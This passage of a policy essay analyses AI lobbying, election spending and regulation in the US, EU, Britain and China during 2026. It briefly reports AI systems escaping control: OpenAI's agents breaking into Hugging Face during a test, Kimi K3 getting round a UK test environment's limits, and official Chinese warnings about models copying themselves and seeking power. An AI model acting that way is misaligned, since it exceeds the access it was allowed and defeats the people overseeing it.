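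A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit that, in words quoted by WYSU (2026), "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit money on condition that none of it goes to elections, and that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. This condition has limited effect if the nonprofit can cover its other expenses with Anthropic's money and spend other donations on campaigns.

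By late June, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the primaries, against $22 million by groups such as Leading the Future, Fortune (2026) reports. Almost half of all the money went on one race, in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. He had complained that technology companies say one thing in public and lobby for another. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

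Leading the Future's record looks much better when measured by wins, but a high win rate can be very weak evidence of influence. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two results were still pending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that a network can produce such figures by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, won 91% of its races overall, including all 74 with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

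In the autumn, Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by 4 November. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported that the AI networks had spent $79 million over the whole election cycle, most of it before November.

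These losses do not prove that AI money put voters off, because Democrats won control of Congress and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, as did many other Republicans. But Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and he had little reason to exaggerate the failure of a network his colleague had funded.

The spending could still affect lawmakers it did not target. If the campaign against Bores persuaded only 100 of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States to drop an AI bill, Leading the Future paid about $81,000 per legislator, which is cheap by the standards of American politics. Bills that legislators decided not to write are hard to count. The campaign could also have encouraged AI bills, since Bores told the Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

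Brockman's donations also make OpenAI's position less clear. Its chief executive asked for a coordinated slowdown in September while Brockman, its president, was funding a campaign for light regulation. Brockman gave the money as an individual, and the two men may disagree. Anthropic's position looks more consistent because it paid for a campaign that supported the kind of regulation it had asked for. Its donations also helped it against a rival, and White told WYSU that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

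### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, less than three weeks before the elections, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The main terms appear in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026):

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
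- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its frontier models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

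Under the bill described in *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a federal judge would decide whether to stop a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls Anthropic's bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, which has sponsors from both parties. He argues that Anthropic's bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that Congress might not return to the subject for years after passing a weak law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, points out that evaluators would not need a licence, so the government would have less control over who did the testing.

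Much of the difficulty is in proving that a danger is "imminent". A model that helps someone design a pathogen might lead to deaths a year later, after months of laboratory work. The government would have to convince a judge that this danger was imminent before anyone had misused the model.

Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department had forced its two best models offline with a single letter. A court hearing would have protected the company from that, and would protect any other developer the government disliked, so the requirement served a reasonable principle as well as Anthropic's commercial interests. Combining it with such a high threshold is harder to justify, because a judge could also check whether the government had met a lower one.

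Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating openly since June. That rebuts the charge that it hid its general aims, but not the charge that it hid the wording. Anthropic conceded that its text on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The passage was awkward for the company because it had endorsed SB 53 and paid a group to defend state laws against a weak federal replacement.

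Amodei had also publicly asked for a slower pace in September, but nothing in the draft's reported terms would have slowed anyone down. The draft may have predated his change of view. It may also have been a bill that Anthropic thought the Republican Congress of the time could pass. The second reason weakened in November, because the Congress that meets in January 2027 may accept stricter rules.

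### What lawmakers stand to gain

Lawmakers have their own incentives. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Those companies pay taxes and employ voters there, so a governor who signs a strict law may be blamed if one of them leaves.

Voters want different things from donors, but their pressure on politicians is mostly about data centres. Stan notes that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats. A politician can respond by opposing a data centre near people's homes and still vote for lenient rules on the models that run in it. Donors care more about the vote on models, which far fewer voters will notice.

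Lawmakers also need help with a technical subject. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who recognise their limited understanding turn to people who know more, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the answer. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Another interviewee expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be "highly sought after" by industry. A staff member hoping for a job in industry has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies while writing the rules.

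### Capture or informed advice

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a law that companies helped to write is not capture if it serves the public interest.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in which they showed experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews. This means steering what lawmakers discuss, for example by claiming that any regulation would help China. They named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10 and the selective release of information in nine. They named donations in only four, so the election spending of 2026 was a substantial change.

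Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. One said that adding a legal barrier made no sense when training a model already cost a billion dollars.

The study is useful for identifying ways companies might influence policy, but it does not measure how much influence they had. Ten of the 17 interviews were with people from think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before the fights over all three state bills. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a darker view, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

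Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities and others had sent to American federal agencies on 40 AI matters, and used language models to extract the sources cited. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material.

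This evidence counts against one theory of capture, at least in public comments. It does not cover private meetings, where a company might be far more persuasive. A comment without citations may still contain valuable experience. The researchers also did not test whether agencies followed anyone's advice. A final rule that matched what companies wanted would not prove capture, because the companies might have been right.

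Evidence of several other kinds would help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | Suggests informed advice | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements and private requests | They match | The private request is much weaker |
| Experts with no stake | They recommend the same change | They object, or nobody asked them |
| Effect of an amendment | Similar protection at a lower cost | A lower cost because the protection has gone |
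| What the company does later | It still cannot do what it called impractical | It does so soon afterwards |

The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 fit the last column fairly well. The governor's own experts had favoured outside checks, cutting the audits removed a real protection, and a year later companies agreed to hire auditors. But no public record shows who persuaded the legislators, so the cut can't be tied to industry. The legislators may have cut the audits to avoid a second veto.

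Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 are a closer case. The company made its main requests in a public letter, which counts in its favour. Scholars disagreed about whether the state knew enough to judge a safety plan in advance, but the amendments did weaken the state's power to act before a disaster. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill looks worse on the first test, because Amodei was publicly asking for more than it contained. That comparison was possible only because someone leaked the text.

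## The European Union, Britain and China: rules, growth and rivalry

AI companies lobby outside the United States too. In late 2023, the French and German governments sided with two young European AI companies and came close to removing binding duties on general-purpose models from the European Union's AI Act. Britain and China have promised AI laws, but neither had passed one by December 2026. Officials in Brussels, London and Beijing all hope that AI will bring growth and worry that their own restraint would help others.

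### The fight over general-purpose models in Europe

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft set rules according to how people would use a system, and was stricter on software that sorts job applications than on spam filters. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, because people can use one model for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models, then called "foundation models".

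The member states also had to agree. At a meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy suddenly opposed the rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) writes that the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Ten days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three governments instead wanted codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

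Fortune (2023) suggested that the reason was the two governments' ties to AI developers in their own countries. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from the software company SAP and the engineering company Bosch. In France, Cédric O led lobbying for the developer Mistral. He was a co-founder of the company and a close ally of President Macron, and had been the country's digital minister until 2022.

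The governments also had an argument beyond their own interests. They wrote in a joint paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The Commission had built its 2021 draft on the same principle, so the governments did not invent it to benefit Mistral. But the principle works badly for dangers that arise before a customer uses the model. For example, rules on customers' uses would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test.

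Critics objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed the codes. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, called the plan "regulation-washing". On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models could leave the whole Act weakened. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and it kept binding duties:

- Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this.
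- Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.
- The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

A 3% fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has kept this threshold and that officials can also consider what a model can do and how many people use it.

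The three governments' resistance partly succeeded. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and the think tank Chatham House concludes that France and Germany succeeded in weakening the duties. The governments' plans for national companies were less successful. Mistral took an investment from Microsoft in February 2024, and Aleph Alpha stopped competing that year to build the largest models.

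### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from the original Act and from summaries by two law firms, CMS and White & Case (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| What the duties cover | Planned start | New start |
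|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring, lending and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records that talks failed on 29 April 2026 and succeeded on 7 May after nine hours. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The close deadline left legislators who disliked the terms little time to hold out for better ones.

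The official reason for the delay was practical. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their systems complied, but Freshfields, another law firm, explains that these would not be ready in time. Several member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Some delay was reasonable, because a company would struggle to prove that its hiring software met an unfinished standard.

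Businesses had also argued that the rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness. Goswami and colleagues report that more than 40 of Europe's most influential companies signed an open letter asking for a delay to the Act's strictest requirements. They also report that Apple and Meta had held back AI features in Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation, although Apple's main complaint was about a separate competition law. According to Chatham House, the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

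The amendment also exempts AI in machinery from having to meet both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. This change is unrelated to the late standards. Negotiators agreed to it after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country exports a lot of machinery. Germany's previous government had argued in 2023 that the EU should regulate applications of AI and not the models, but when the rules on applications were about to start, Merz's government sought relief from those too. Both governments wanted to protect German industry.

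This may also explain which duties survived. Most companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese, so European voters and employers bear little of the cost of regulating them, while the high-risk duties fall on thousands of European banks, manufacturers and public bodies. But legislators never gave this as a reason, and the general-purpose rules were also easier to leave alone because they were already in force.

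The competitiveness argument is weaker as an explanation of why Europe fell behind, because the EU had few leading AI companies before any part of the Act applied. Chatham House points to Europe's limited chip manufacturing and small pool of talent, and a 16-month delay changes neither. The delay does save European companies money and give them time to prepare. But during those months, the harm from faulty systems will fall on the people they wrongly turn down for jobs or loans, so part of the delay's effect is an externality.

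National Law Review warns businesses against reading the amendment as a general pause in European AI regulation. That seems right, because the EU is still the only one of the three governments with binding rules that apply across the most capable models. The effect of those rules will depend on enforcement, and a government that wants American investment may hesitate to impose a billion-dollar fine.

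### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain first focused on AI safety. In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and advises ministers. Chatham House calls the institute's budget of £100 million over two years significant, but says major private laboratories spend more than that in a week.

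The Labour party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government then repeatedly delayed the bill. In his January 2025 AI strategy, quoted in Computer Weekly, Starmer said he wanted to "mainline" AI into the country's veins and complained that "blockers" had got in the way of growth. The next month, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The two countries signed a technology deal in September 2025.

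Chatham House argues that ministers chose American investment, and rules closer to America's, over the regulation they had promised. The sequence of events fits this explanation, though ministers also had an unresolved copyright dispute with musicians and writers. The change of name affected the institute's work less than critics feared. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that after the Paris summit the institute built an international coalition with Canada, Amazon, Anthropic and others to study how to keep AI predictable and under human oversight.

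Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. This makes hosting safety work attractive to Britain. Officials learn early what new models can do, including to British hospitals and banks. Foreign governments ask for their help, and researchers who might have left for San Francisco have a reason to stay. Courting investment brings computing power, jobs and goodwill in Washington.

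These two aims conflict when the institute needs something a company would rather not give. The institute can test unreleased models because their developers allow it, and a company that disliked the results could refuse next time. A law could make access compulsory, but ministers feared it would drive investors away. The institute doesn't need permission to test open-weight models. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round the limits of one of the institute's test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

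Putting off the bill did not secure the investment either. OpenAI paused a large computing project in north-east England in April 2026, according to *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese commentary (Zhou, 2026). The first stage would have used 8,000 advanced chips, with room to grow to 31,000. Zhou writes that British industrial electricity cost about four times as much as in the United States, and that a grid connection could take three to eight years. OpenAI also mentioned regulatory conditions, so a strict AI law might have made matters worse. But cheaper electricity would probably have helped this project more than delaying the bill did.

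### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The journalist Manthorpe had found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham or his team, even though Washington's decision to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable had alarmed AI thinkers in other countries. UnHerd (2026) reported that his advisers did want a strategy that depended less on the United States, but asked which country they planned to turn to instead, since America and China dominate the field.

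By the end of November AI was one of his main concerns. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their view that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was close to a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four points, which the Prime Minister's Office (2026) lists in *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

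- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Several things may have changed Burnham's mind. The institute's warning was blunt, and a week earlier someone had attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, so fast that Burnham suspected the attackers had used AI. The G20 presidency also gave him a rare chance to lead on a subject where Britain has more expertise than most countries. Worry about the risk and the wish for an international role would have led to much the same speech, so the speech doesn't show how much each mattered to him.

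His promises at home were narrower. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and the latest Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He also promised to pass a cyber security bill. He announced no bill on AI models, and asked the companies to cooperate with the institute voluntarily.

A country in Britain's position has a good reason to prefer an international agreement. Suppose a British law on AI models would prevent £100 billion of expected harm worldwide and cost the country £3 billion in lost investment (both figures are invented). Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if the harm were spread evenly, British people would gain less than £1 billion. Britain would lose by passing the law alone, even though the world as a whole would benefit greatly. If every G20 member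 adopted the same law, investors would have few places to go, and most of the £3 billion cost would disappear.

By the same calculation, there is little to lose by asking for an agreement that may never be reached. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that Britain should legislate anyway, because only developers can prevent some harms. Road safety similarly depends on both rules for drivers and seat belts that manufacturers have to fit. Britain could make compliance with such a law a condition of selling to British customers, but it would risk losing access to some models.

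### What different Chinese institutions want

China has rules on algorithms, chatbots and synthetic content but no general AI law. Several institutions with different jobs make its AI policy, as Allison would expect, though foreigners often describe it as one person's plan. Outsiders see much less of the bargaining between these institutions than of similar bargaining in Washington. The aims in this table are inferences from each institution's role and conduct.

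| Institution | What it probably wants | What it did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Control over information, and AI that obeys people | Issued guidelines on AI agents with other bodies |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner | Growth from using AI across the economy | Promoted "AI+", a programme to spread AI through industry, and promised a law |
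| Ministry of Commerce | Sensitive technology kept in China, and bargaining power abroad | Drafted export controls with the science ministry |
| Local governments | Investment, jobs and credit with Beijing | Offered new support for AI companies |
| Companies | Customers, capital and freedom to expand abroad | Released cheap, capable models with open weights |

The regulator has planned for loss of control since at least September 2024. A safety framework from that month, written under its guidance, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Under the May 2026 guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

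The planners put more weight on getting AI used. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to spread AI through the economy, starting with dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and disaster relief. Han (2026) reports in *Improving the "AI+" Policy System* that the commission also wants test centres in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine to make AI easier for companies to adopt.

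Local officials have their own reasons to join in, since their careers have long depended partly on local growth. By September, many places had published five-year plans that featured AI+. These incentives create a principal-agent problem for the central government. If leaders in Beijing wanted AI to develop more slowly, they would have to persuade city and provincial officials to give up projects that bring in jobs and tax revenue.

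China's developers compete hard with one another and with American companies. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Zhou says came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking. DeepSeek and Zhipu soon followed with strong models. All three companies let anyone download the weights, and they charge a fraction of American prices for online use. Open weights help a Chinese company win foreign customers who would not trust it with their data.

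### The promised law and the essay in Qiushi

At the same press conference, Wang said that the government would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that the justice minister had also promised in March to speed up AI legislation. IThome's *China's Planners Will Speed Up the AI Law* (2026) reports that the commission made the same promise in July, while praising the size of the latest Chinese models.

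Officials have promised the law three times in a year and have not yet delivered it, but the repetition suggests that the subject matters to them. The law may also promote AI as much as restrain it. The planners announced it at an event about new sources of growth, and they want further laws to secure supplies of data and computing power.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published the essay *How to Address the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) under the name Qing Yuan. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warns that during an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of self-improvement, AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Few Western governments have said anything as stark in an official publication.

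Qing's argument is also political. The essay attacks "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, for repeatedly imposing export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Pointing to a shared danger is a useful way to press a rival to drop its restrictions. The proposed remedies are also mild compared with the danger described. A follow-up on the journal's website, *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), calls for firm red lines but also room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

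### Export controls on Chinese AI

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies that companies could not export freely, including 23 in AI. Officials said they wanted to prevent "misuse and abuse" (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The draft would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of agents built for defence or core government work, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper.

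Exporters of the most capable models would need a licence. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, sets out the thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold
- at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for a model's weights
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The draft covers transfers of the technology and deployment of the models abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use a Chinese model over the internet. Technology that is already public is exempt, including the open versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's latest model. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it would need a licence.

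Under this exemption, a company that publishes its weights may escape the controls, while one that keeps them private has to apply. Unless officials treat publication itself as an export, the draft gives companies a reason to release models that nobody can recall, even though officials say they want to prevent misuse.

Rong traces the controls partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, the investment office of China's state planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The founders and their investors lost the proceeds of the sale because officials wanted to keep the technology under Chinese control.

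The draft and the Manus case are about who gets Chinese AI, and neither would slow its development. But they show that the government will impose large costs on its own companies when it thinks security is at stake.

### Would China ever slow down?

American officials and companies often answer proposals for a slowdown by saying that China would carry on. Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in September for that reason, and Jacob Coxon heard talk of China at Anthropic. In the race models, this belief is enough to keep a careful company racing. But people who make the claim can mean that China would not stop alone, that it would never join an agreement, or that it would cheat on one.

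There is strong evidence that China would not unilaterally stop developing AI, including its AI+ programme, its subsidies and its new models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong (2026) wrote in *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?*, published on Qiushi's website, that loss of control was a real risk but that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. The American government would not stop unilaterally either.

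Still, Chinese officials have held back an important industry during a race because they feared losing control, in this case mainly over political content. In 2023 Chinese developers had to wait for the authorities' approval before opening their chatbots to the general public, and Baidu opened its chatbot only at the end of August, nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The wait affected release more than research.

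Whether China would join an agreement is much less certain. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control. Wang told reporters in November that no country could solve AI safety alone and called for shared standards and warnings, according to Sina Finance's *All Countries Must Face AI Safety Challenges Together* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July. The state newspaper China Daily even used the headline "Better slow than sorry" for an interview with the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

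None of these people offered to slow anything down. When Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. Self-interest can explain that reaction even if China takes the danger seriously, because a slowdown that froze everyone's position would leave China behind. Writing from London, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a cover for rivalry with Beijing. China might respond differently to an offer that also relaxed American controls on chips, although many in Washington would think that gave up too much.

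Cheating is the most serious difficulty. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training. It expects no enforceable agreement at present, and holds the United States equally responsible because the US government sees no reason to bind its own industry. Open weights help only a little, since outsiders can test a finished model but cannot see what its developer is training next. Inspectors might instead monitor large data centres and chips, which would reveal fewer secrets, but no government has tried this for AI.

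Public statements are not enough to establish what China's leaders would accept. Officials write partly for developing countries and partly for use in negotiations, and censorship makes it hard to know how many people disagree. The Qiushi essay could reflect real alarm among leaders, a tactic against export controls, or both. The United States has not publicly made a detailed and verifiable offer, so there is also no record of how China responds to one. A Chinese official who read Trump's promise not to "stifle" AI could just as easily conclude that America would never slow down.

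China's answer also matters less for a short slowdown than for a long one. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are six months ahead and start working at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, so the Chinese would take a year to catch up. The real lead may be shorter, and some officials would see any loss of it as a danger. But American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is true, slower progress in America would slow China as well.

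The belief that China will never slow down suits anyone who wants to develop AI faster. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to check it carefully. The American and Chinese governments now have a chance to do so in talks on AI, which they agreed to begin after Xi visited the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). If American negotiators proposed that both countries limit their largest training runs and let inspectors count the chips, they would learn more from China's reply than from another year of speeches.
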